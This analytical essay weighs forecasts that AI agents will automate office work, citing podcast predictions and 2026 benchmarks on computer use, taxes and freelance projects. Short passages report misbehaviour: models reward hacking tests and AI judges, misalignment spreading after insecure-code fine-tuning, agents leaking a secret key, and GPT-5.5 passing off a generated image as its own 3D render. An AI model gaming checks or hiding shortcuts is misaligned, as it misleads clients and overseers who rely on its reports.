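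At least one recent leading model still cheats often enough to distort measurements. METR's June 2026 measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how METR counted cheating. No single rate applies, because how often models cheat depends on the task and the opportunities it offers.

Reward hacking is more serious when the work is hard to check. If a model tampers with a software test, an engineer can compare the program with what it was supposed to do. But when a model learns to please an AI judge, its scores rise just as they would if the work were improving. Motwani and colleagues discovered that their fixed rubric had stopped working only because they also compared the stories in a separate evaluation. Rubrics reduce the need for expert judgement, but a company training a model to give business advice would still need a similar independent check, probably by experts, and would have to repeat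 it as the model found new ways to raise its score without giving better advice.

The habit of cheating may also spread to other tasks. Douglas suggested to Patel that a model rewarded for faking tests learns to get the reward in whatever way works, not just to fake tests. Bricken mentioned an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on insecure code, after which it also encouraged people to commit crimes. Training on a narrow task had changed its behaviour in areas unrelated to programming. If cheating spread in this way, an employer would have to look for it in the work that is hardest to check.

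## Could office work be automated by collecting data for every task?

If skill at maths and code does not carry over to the rest of office work, under premise 5 models could still be taught that work one task at a time. Bricken told Patel that this would automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped and people had to "hand spoon every single task" to the models. Douglas agreed, though he did not think progress had stalled.

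The argument has two parts. The technical claim is that existing algorithms could learn any office task from enough data of the right kind. The economic claim, which is easier to check, is that this data would cost far less than office workers' salaries.

### When teaching a task pays

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one million office workers earning $80,000 each cost their employers $80 billion a year. If a developer spends $1 billion training an agent that takes over 5 percent of their work, employers save $4 billion a year before running costs.

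That assumes the agent never fails and nobody checks it. Suppose instead that a person has to redo every failed task from scratch, and express the costs of checking and running the agent as shares of what a person would have cost to do the same work. Then:

yearly saving = wage bill × share of work attempted × (success rate − checking cost − running cost)

| Share of work attempted | Success rate | Checking cost | Running cost | Yearly saving | Time to recover $1 billion |
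|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | $4 billion | 3 months |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 10% | $2.4 billion | 5 months |
| 5% | 60% | 40% | 10% | $0.4 billion | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 10% | −$0.4 billion | never |
| 0.5% | 90% | 20% | 10% | $0.24 billion | about 4 years |

If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and needs only light checking, the training could cost twice as much and still pay for itself within a year. If it succeeds 50 percent of the time and a person spends half as long on checking as the task would have taken, using the agent loses money even if the training was free. Large salaries are therefore not enough to justify the training, which also has to make the agent reliable enough that people can mostly leave it alone.

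Mistakes that nobody notices can cost more than failures that somebody redoes. If one task in 50 goes wrong unnoticed, and each mistake costs 30 times as much as the task, the losses equal 60 percent of the wages for that work, which would wipe out the entire $2.4 billion.

The developer also receives only what employers pay for the agent. If it charged a quarter of the $2.4 billion, it would need 20 months to recover its $1 billion. That is still a good return, so on plausible assumptions Douglas and Bricken are right that teaching common tasks pays. But this covers only 5 percent of the work, and a developer will start with the tasks that most people share.

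### Recordings, environments and graders

Patel asked what data they had in mind, and whether it meant recording everything people do at work. Douglas imagined a mixture. He said that if developers could pre-train a model on "every screen in America", they could design very different RL tasks from those the existing internet allows. The recordings would show the model what competent work looks like, so it would sometimes finish a long task, and developers could then reward only the finished result.

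No such collection of recordings exists, so developers buy or build simulated workplaces. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain described this industry in Epoch AI's newsletter after consulting 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. A typical product consists of an environment, a task and a grader. For spreadsheet work, the environment might be a working copy of Excel, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales data, and the grader is a program that compares the result with a correct table. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. Other suppliers imitate Airbnb and set tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates, or imitate a Bloomberg terminal and set tasks such as finding companies' growth rates over five years.

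Developers also save successful attempts and train models to imitate them. This helps when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

Because RL needs a mixture of successes and failures, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves, and the developer has to keep buying harder ones.

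### What the industry charges

Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though very complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A simple imitation of a website costs about $20,000, but a faithful copy of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and a lab pays four or five times as much to be the only customer.

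Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but the report does not establish what the company spent. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Computing still costs laboratories much more than human data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Douglas pointed out in May 2025 that if laboratories spent as much on human data as on computing, Scale AI would be earning something like $10 billion. Scale AI's 2024 revenue was just over $1.4 billion, according to SemiAnalysis.

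The two kinds of spending are closer for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that an attempt at a task will soon take about 500,000 tokens. With 64 attempts at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task, and a developer that uses the task in five runs spends $2,400. Mechanize concludes that buying cheaper tasks is a false economy. The company sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its estimate is probably high. A laboratory can run its own model for less than customers pay, and using 16 attempts, as in R1-Zero's training, would reduce the total to $600. But even $600 is more than the cheapest tasks cost, so a cheap task with a faulty grader can easily waste more money on compute than it saved.

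Money may not be the main constraint. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Suppliers have to make sure contractors aren't using language models to write the tasks. They also go through many rounds of revision to stop models from gaming the graders. One researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to build faulty copies of websites, which are useless for training.

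The suppliers expected office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides, to be a major source of growth. One founder said maths tasks were easy to create but transferred less well to other skills, and another person thought demand for them might be shrinking. Laboratories also work with software companies that know their own products. Anthropic, for example, works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Other companies resist. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

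The industry's growth shows that laboratories think it is worth paying to teach agents particular kinds of office work, but whether the training makes agents reliable depends on how they perform in actual jobs.

### A decade of grinding

Patel asked whether developers would have to build a special environment for every skill and spend a decade working through them. Douglas pointed to the trade-off between people's time and computing power, and noted that a university can have doctoral students mark work only because it has few students. Patel thought the economics should favour models, because a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill over every copy of a model. Douglas agreed that companies were willing to pay to some degree.

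Patel's point about copies also implies a limit, because the cost of training a skill that few people use is spread over few copies. At the prices above, a task costs roughly $2,600 to $4,400 to build and use in training. Suppose 2,000 people do a specialised job for $80,000 each, and an agent takes over 5 percent of their work with a 90 percent success rate and the same costs as before. Employers save $4.8 million a year, which would pay for 1,000 training tasks within a year. If a single office of 20 people has its own way of doing things, the same calculation gives a saving of $48,000 a year, enough for 11 to 18 tasks.

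Patel stressed that everyone's job is different. An accounts clerk learns which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and which manager wants a phone call before a large payment. Nobody builds a simulation to teach the clerk these things. If such details are only a small part of the job, an agent can leave them to people and do the rest. If they affect most of the work, an agent that knows accounting in general will keep making mistakes that a clerk with six months' experience would not.

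### Patel's essay of June 2025

The following month, Patel (2025) developed this objection in an essay on when to expect AGI. He said he had probably spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. They tidied transcripts, picked out clips and helped to write essays, all short tasks in which the model reads and writes text. He rated their work five out of ten. He thought the main problem was that he could not help them get better at the job, whereas his human editors had improved by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked.

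He compared the available methods to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt and leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has also never played, reads the notes before trying. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

After he had rejected four paragraphs of an essay and rewritten them himself, a model might start making good suggestions for the fifth, but it would lose what it had learned when the session closed. Summaries did not solve the problem. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement that had taken some effort, because its summary had left out the reason for it.

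He therefore rejected Bricken's claim. He thought that if progress stopped, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear, and that more data would make little difference without continual learning. Models could do many parts of a job tolerably well but could not build up the context an employee needs.

He was also doubtful about computer use, for three reasons. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can score the result, and processing images takes extra compute. There is no large public collection of recorded computer use for pre-training. Ideas that look simple in hindsight also take a long time to get working, as the two years between GPT-4 and o1 showed. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes, including chasing missing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. His date for an AI that learns any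 white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032.

The essay shows that cheap data alone may not produce a useful colleague, but its figure of 25 percent is a guess, and its examples come from one small business and the models of mid-2025. The saxophone analogy also makes the problem look harder than it is in most offices. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that is hard to convey in words, but a firm can write down much of what its staff know about clients and procedures. A pre-trained model would already have some relevant knowledge when given those notes.

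Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism in a reply below the essay. He agreed that mass automation was unlikely without further progress, but thought ordinary fine-tuning and a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems if a company offered them in a convenient form. In his view, people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what RL does. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He also thought most agents failed for other reasons. On software tasks that take a person three hours, they were usually confused or poor at working independently.

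### Notes, context and changed weights

Bricken had already replied in the interview by asking whether Patel was giving his models enough context and the tools to find more. He added that people receive a lot of teaching, including weekly meetings with managers and homework that breaks hard problems into parts. Patel replied that models surely got at least as much instruction for every task they learned. Douglas suspected that a feedback loop built around the podcast would make a model extremely good at the work, but no product let customers set one up.

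Patel himself pointed out that models that could learn at work would have an advantage over people, because a single model could combine what its copies learned. If one copy learned to make podcasts and another learned to do AI research, the model could have both skills. Unusual tasks would also take less effort to teach, because a lesson from one office would help every other office with the same problem. In the June essay, he suggested that such a model might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved the algorithms further.

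Pooling lessons on this scale probably requires changing the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains that this is difficult because training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material with the new. They can also freeze the main model and train a small set of extra weights, a method called low-rank adaptation, but this suits small adjustments better than large new skills.

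Running a separate model for each customer could also be expensive. In August 2026, Patel estimated in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. Providers manage this today because thousands of customers share the same weights. A large company with its own version might have enough traffic, but one person with a personal version could need over a hundred times as much computation for the same work. Adding small sets of weights to a shared model would largely avoid this problem. If they aren't enough, big employers will get agents that learn on the job long before an office of 20 does.

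### Amodei's reply

Patel (2025) returned to the subject in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asking why anyone would spend so much on training models to use a web browser or Excel if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he argued, AGI is not close. He put a similar question to Dario Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Amodei answered that Anthropic was not trying to teach every skill. Like Douglas, he compared RL to early pre-training. GPT-1 was trained mainly on fiction and generalised poorly, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and could do things it had not been trained to do. This is a reasonable answer to Patel's dilemma, but it depends on premise 4. A company that buys environments to teach general skills is relying on skills to transfer, while the fallback is meant to work even if they do not.

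Amodei said first that continual learning might not be necessary. Pre-training and RL give a model far wider knowledge than any person has, and the model can learn more from its context, the text it can consider at once. He thought this might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and was certain it would bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He said Anthropic's engineers rarely complained that Claude had not spent a year at the company. An agent reads the existing code and learns in minutes what might take a new employee months.

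Patel replied that code is unusual because it serves as a written memory of the work, and few other jobs have anything like it. He seems to be right. An insurance office may have complete records of its claims but nothing in writing about which brokers tend to exaggerate. An agent can work some of this out from old emails, but only if they contain the evidence and the agent has permission to read them.

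Amodei compared reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning. If a million tokens held one working week, six months on the job would take about 26 million. Amodei considered longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Patel pointed out that users had noticed models getting worse as their contexts filled up.

Amodei also saw a "good chance" that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. Patel asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would suit him as well as a human editor who had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, or by February 2029 at the latest, and called this roughly a 50/50 hunch.

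### Has anyone solved continual learning?

Douglas went further and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. He did not define "satisfying", so people could disagree about whether the prediction came true. In his December essay, Patel expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

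The best-known research result at the start of the year was Google's Nested Learning, which gives a network some layers that change quickly in response to new information and others that change slowly to protect old knowledge. Its test model, HOPE, outperformed standard models on several benchmarks. But HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just made models "forget a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that it was enough.

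In August 2026, Patel was still discussing continual learning as a future development. He repeated that models could not do whole jobs as well as people while they had to pass themselves text files between sessions. He had held this view for more than a year, so it is not independent evidence, but the laboratories have strong reason to announce a solution if they have one. With less than three months of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks likely to fail if it means that a model learns a job as a person does. Someone who counts better notes and longer contexts could call it partly right. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks larger versions of today's systems will eventually be indistinguishable from systems that learn as people do.

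### Could better algorithms remove the need for data?

In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether a shortage of data would keep AI from quickly taking over most work. Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that it would not, but for a very different reason from Bricken's. It accepts that existing algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. Its scenario relies on better ones, in three stages:

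1. Developers continue to scale up training until AI matches people at AI research.
2. AI systems then improve AI software faster and faster, a process known as a software intelligence explosion. One result is an algorithm that can learn a job from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer.
3. Companies gather those examples throughout the economy. In competitive industries, Forethought guesses, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

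For the last stage, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras. In four months, they would collect about 300 years of experience. That might be plenty for an algorithm that learns like a person, but perhaps not for current algorithms. Forethought is responding to the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. If each person completed one task a day, 1,000 people would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to record one million examples. Developers could hire more people for common jobs, but some jobs don't have enough workers to record.

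Forethought also considers whether employers would agree to share their data. Many firms depend on knowledge their competitors lack, and AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought thinks a developer could pay a firm more for the data than it was worth to the firm, or train a version of its model that only that firm may use. Once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted AI, the others would find it hard to refuse to do the same. But exclusive versions would slow learning, because the developer couldn't combine lessons from different firms.

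The argument depends mostly on the second stage. Forethought expects an algorithm developed on digital tasks to work elsewhere because learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method could learn either game, and the network design behind language models also works for images and sound. These examples support the claim well, but DeepSeek's failure to make AlphaGo's search method work for language shows that methods do not always transfer. Forethought is unsure whether training a model from scratch will become as efficient as human learning, and relies partly on models getting better at learning from context and on AI-generated data.

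The analysis assumes that progress speeds up enormously, so it does not support the claim that companies could automate office work even if progress stopped. According to the analysis, the need for data might also significantly delay the first stage it describes. RL still seems to generalise only to a limited extent, so developers might have to record AI researchers at work or build environments for most parts of their job. They would again be teaching AI task by task, but for one occupation instead of hundreds, and the laboratories already employ the researchers and own the computers they work on.

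## How have the dated predictions turned out?

Forecasts for 2030 are hard to judge in 2026, but the May 2025 interview also included predictions with much earlier deadlines. Bricken told Patel to "hold us accountable" for them. The table lists the guests' predictions, along with a forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, another Anthropic researcher, that models would work autonomously for a full day in 2026.

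| Prediction | Deadline | Hedge | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | Bricken expected wide variation between tasks | Met on well-specified software tasks |
| An agent applies three effects in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | None ("Totally") | Probably met, judging by similar short tasks |
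| Agents book flights | May 2026 | None | Probably met for simple bookings |
| Agents are at least weakly robust at computer use | May 2026 | Companies might have concentrated on coding | Met on short tasks, missed on long ones |
| Agents still can't do taxes "with a high degree of trust" | May 2026 | They would manage to click through the software | Correct |
| Agents reliably fill in company expense reports | End of 2026 | None ("Absolutely") | Doubtful for complicated claims |
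| Agents point out what they are unsure about | End of 2026 | Tricky to do all the time | Doubtful |
| Agents reliably do taxes, including sorting the receipts | End of 2026 | Only if someone at a laboratory cares | Calculation nearly solved with help, the rest unproven |
| Models work autonomously for a full day (Schrittwieser) | 2026 | Recent trends had to continue | Met more often than not on software tasks |
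| A drop-in white-collar worker exists | May 2027 | "Very likely" | Open |
| A drop-in white-collar worker exists | May 2030 | "Almost overdetermined" | Open |

The software forecast has held up well. Douglas gave two standards, close to a day of a junior engineer's work and a couple of hours of competent work. METR's 50 percent time horizon reached about 12 hours in February 2026, three months before the deadline. If a fatal mistake is equally likely at any minute, a model with that horizon will finish an eight-hour task about 63 percent of the time and a two-hour task about 89 percent of the time. So agents had clearly met the two-hour standard and could meet the day-long one more often than not. The same figures support Schrittwieser's forecast, unless "autonomously" means nobody needs to check the work. Both results hold only for well-specified tasks like METR's.

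### The comparison with 2007

Douglas had already admitted in May 2025 that agents were worse at computer use than he had expected a year earlier. He called this a "temporary lapse".

Patel suggested that the clumsy computer-use demonstrations of 2025 might be at the same stage as language models in 2007, rather than months away from working. Two Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, had told him about a 2007 language model trained on two trillion tokens. It was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the same short sequence before. In hindsight it was an early step towards today's systems, but building them took many more years, new techniques and far more computing power. Patel also listed things that a real job involves besides operating software, such as interruptions, changing requirements and deciding what to do first.

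Douglas replied that the ingredients already existed. Developers can turn everything on a screen into tokens, and models can see, draw boxes around the items in an image, and reason about difficult concepts. He said computer use differed from coding only in being slightly harder to turn into tasks with good feedback, and he expected that enough effort would overcome this. He added that no laboratory had a thousand people working as hard as they could on computer use, and that developers were building every part of a model as well as they could under severe time pressure.

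Patel then asked what it would mean if agents were not even "weakly robust" at computer use by May 2026. Douglas said he would be extremely surprised. It would suggest that computer use was strangely difficult, and he would lengthen his timelines. He allowed one exception, which he called his "escape patch". If agents were dramatically better at coding than at computer use, the companies might have put every spare person and dollar into coding. He did not expect to need this exception, because he thought computer use was valuable enough for companies to care about.

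His computer use forecast is the best test of his reasoning, because it is the only one in the interview that came with a statement of what failure would mean. His reply to the 2007 comparison can also be tested. If computer use differs from coding only in that feedback is slightly harder to get, agents should be a little worse at it than at coding, and should catch up as companies give it more attention.

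### Short tasks and long ones

The standard test at the time was OSWorld, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes as 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS.

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could complete 83.5 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld test. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026). The tasks use ordinary programs, including Chrome and GIMP, a free image editor similar to Photoshop, so an agent at that time could probably apply three effects to a photograph or make a simple flight booking. The model still failed about one task in six, which is too often to call flight booking "totally solved", the phrase Patel used and Douglas agreed with.

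Yuan and colleagues thought such scores gave a misleading picture of real work, and built a harder test, OSWorld 2.0. It has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. An agent might have to combine information from an inbox, a bank account and an old report. In some tasks, a new message arrives midway and changes what the agent should do. In others, a simulated user can answer questions if the agent asks.

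The test's full-completion score counts only tasks that the agent finishes correctly, while its partial score gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task. The table shows the best result for each of four models.

| Model | Tasks fully completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | $26 |
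| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22 |

The partial scores make the models look much closer to useful than they are. If an agent gathers the right receipts and enters the right amounts but never submits the claim, it has passed most of the checkpoints, but the employee still hasn't got the money. Partial scores are a better guide to whether models are improving, because they count progress on tasks the models don't finish.

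Opus 4.8 also cost more than an employee would have. Its average attempt cost more than $64, the price of 1.6 hours of an employee's time at $40 an hour. Counting the failures, each task it completed cost about $350. In June 2026 a firm would have lost money by giving such work to the best agent, though prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly.

Task length explains part of the drop from 83.5 to 20.6 percent. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But if every two minutes of work carried the 16.5 percent risk of failure of a short OSWorld task, an agent would complete a 96-minute task only about once in 5,700 attempts, whereas Opus 4.8 completed about one in five. Its failures on the short test were probably concentrated in certain kinds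 of task, or it recovered from many of its mistakes.

The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They seldom failed because they couldn't click the right button or write the necessary code. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

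This supports Douglas on one point, since models could evidently see and operate a screen well enough. It also counts against the comparison with 2007, because agents went from poor demonstrations to reliable-looking results on short tasks within about a year. But they failed on long tasks because of problems much like the interruptions and changing requirements that Patel listed.

"Weakly robust" is an undemanding standard, and 83.5 percent on two-minute tasks probably meets it, so Douglas did not have to lengthen his timelines. His claim that computer use differs from coding only in having slightly harder feedback has held up less well. METR's software tasks gave a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, whereas the agents in OSWorld 2.0 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. The two tests differ in how strictly they score the work, but the gap is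 too large for scoring alone to explain. Companies may have concentrated on coding, the exception Douglas allowed for, but the benchmark scores aren't enough to tell whether computer use lags because companies neglected it or because it is harder.

Newer models have done better on a related test, Agents' Last Exam. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that agents in this test carry out long professional tasks with real software, and graders compare the results with hidden reference answers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the highest pass rate, 45.9 percent of 122 public tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6 percent. This suggests rapid progress since June, although agents can often write code or type commands instead of using the screen. Yuan and colleagues report that only 34 percent of the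 test's public tasks have graphical software listed as the main tool.

### Expense claims and asking for help

OSWorld 2.0 uses an expense claim as its leading example. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, use an old-fashioned claims website, and find the right amounts in messy receipts. It also has to trace the purchases through email and bank records and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email then changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user.

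Douglas said that agents would "absolutely" fill in receipts for company expense reports reliably by the end of 2026. Whether he will be right depends on how complicated the reports are. Agents already usually complete short tasks similar to entering one clear receipt in a simple form, but they would have to improve very quickly by December to reliably handle longer tasks, like reporting expenses for a business trip with missing documents.

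Patel used a similar example to ask about uncertainty. He said that if he were doing someone's taxes, he would ask whether they had been working at a certain Airbnb or just staying there, and he wanted to know when agents would notice such doubts and raise them. Douglas said they would by the end of 2026, though he thought doing it all the time would be tricky.

Six of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 depend on knowing when to ask. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0 percent on them and GPT-5.5 had 43.1 percent. Six tasks are too few to establish much, but models commonly failed across the whole test by guessing instead of asking.

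Agents also caused damage without noticing. One published a project's code and leaked a secret access key stored with it. Another saw that its computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway. An employer would have to worry about such side effects even when the agent finished the job.

### Taxes

Douglas predicted that by May 2026 agents would click through tax software and search a person's email, but he did not expect anyone to trust the result. He expected agents to do taxes reliably by the end of 2026 only if a laboratory cared enough about the problem, which he thought one person could solve in a month.

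He also remarked that nobody had built a proper test of tax preparation. Two months later Column Tax, a tax software company, published one called *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025). Models had to calculate tax returns from 51 sets of taxpayer information, and the best model got fewer than a third completely right. Models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged which benefits a taxpayer qualified for.

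In *Law and Order* (October 2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues tested newer models on returns from the same collection, updated for the 2025 tax year. They compared asking a model for the answers with asking it to write a program that calculates them. The table shows the percentage of returns with every figure correct.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | Program written in one pass | Program after repairs |
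|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not given | 62.5 | 95 |

Without help, the best models still got most returns wrong. Many of those returns had only a few errors, since GPT-6 filled in 83 percent of the boxes correctly, but one wrong box can spoil a return. Web search helped so much that missing information was probably part of the problem. These results support Douglas's caution about May 2026, because a preparer that gets a third of simple returns wrong is not reliable enough to trust.

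The last column shows scores from the better of two repair methods. In both, the researchers ran the program on worked examples and had the model correct it where the results differed. One method let the model revise the whole program. The researchers' own method found the box that was wrong and had the model rewrite only that box's code. This raised the older GPT-5.5's score from 17.5 to 95 percent, but both Claude models did better when they could revise the whole program.

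The direct answers appear, from the percentages, to cover 50 returns and the programs 40, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. A program could also score perfectly on a few dozen returns and still contain mistakes, since even the full set of 51 exercised only about 73 percent of the alternative paths through the forms. When the researchers checked 50 pieces of code by Opus 5.5 against a reference program, they proved 43 equivalent to it and found errors in six. In the remaining case the mistake was in the reference program, which gave widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

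The resulting program has more than 10,000 lines and covers 26 forms, and some boxes depend on a chain of 30 earlier calculations. Han and colleagues point out that the US tax authority spent $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its own filing system. The comparison favors the model, because Direct File also had to guide taxpayers through the process and submit their returns. The researchers had also split the forms into boxes beforehand and checked the split by hand. Even so, a model wrote thousands of lines of interdependent code that gave correct results on returns it had not seen.

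Douglas's condition, that someone at a laboratory care enough to train for it, has not really been tested, because Han and colleagues trained no model. They gave existing models a way to find and fix their errors, which fits his view that agents do well wherever they have good feedback. Their method also gives employers a cheaper option than RL for work governed by written rules, because a program that has passed its checks can be reused without a model.

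But calculation is only the last part of doing taxes. Patel wanted an agent to go through his inbox, find the hotel bookings and decide whether the champagne was a business expense. TaxCalcBench provides all this information in advance. The work it leaves out is more like the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, most of which agents failed.

### Single tasks and whole projects

Two other tests cover a wider range of office work, and their results seem to conflict. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models of October 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of their output, and performance had been rising roughly linearly.

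The same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects from the freelance market. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them, meaning work that human evaluators judged at least as good as the professional's. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That is an average of 25 hours and about $580 each.

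Scores have risen quickly from this low base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs' most recent leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. The best result has risen from 6 of 240 projects to 51, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

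Some of the improvement came from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent also criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. An employer could use the same setup, so the higher scores are still relevant, but they overstate how much the models alone improved.

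The two tests give different results partly because they define success differently. A model can come close to an expert on most individual pieces of work and still rarely deliver a complete project. One client in the index wanted a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. If a project has five such parts and a model has an independent 75 percent chance of doing each one acceptably, it will get all five right only 24 percent of the time.

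The kind of work also matters, because many freelance projects involve 3D models, video, animation or audio, which require skilled use of graphical software. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model of the room, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not come from the model. A client would discover this only by opening the model, whereas an agent that points out its own doubts would be expected to disclose it.

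How long a task takes a person seems to matter less than one might expect. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects took people longer, though it did on OSWorld 2.0. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. METR's time horizons therefore can't simply be applied to office work in general.

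The index also provides new evidence on whether models can judge work that is hard to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, almost three times the actual 6.25 percent, and its estimate for Opus 4.8 was more than twice the actual rate. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Such overestimates make it riskier to use an AI judge as a reward in RL.

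Neither test shows how close models are to doing a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that AI could take over a profession. An employee often has to work out what the brief should be, rather than receiving it with the necessary files as a freelancer does. Low scores are also limited evidence, because an agent that does poorly at animation might still be able to do a clerk's job.

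### The drop-in worker

Both forecasts of a drop-in worker are still unresolved. Results on OSWorld 2.0 and the Remote Labor Index suggest that no agent is close to taking over an ordinary office job. The 2027 date looks ambitious, because agents would have to go from completing a minority of long tasks to completing nearly all of them within months. But scores on the Remote Labor Index rose eightfold in about a year, so it would be unwise to rule that date out, and the 2030 date allows several more years of such progress.

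The first such workers might also be scarce. Douglas told Patel that a severe shortage of computing power for running models was highly likely in 2027 and 2028. If he is right about the shortage, his forecast of such workers could come true while most firms can't get or afford them, and few people would notice a change in their own office.

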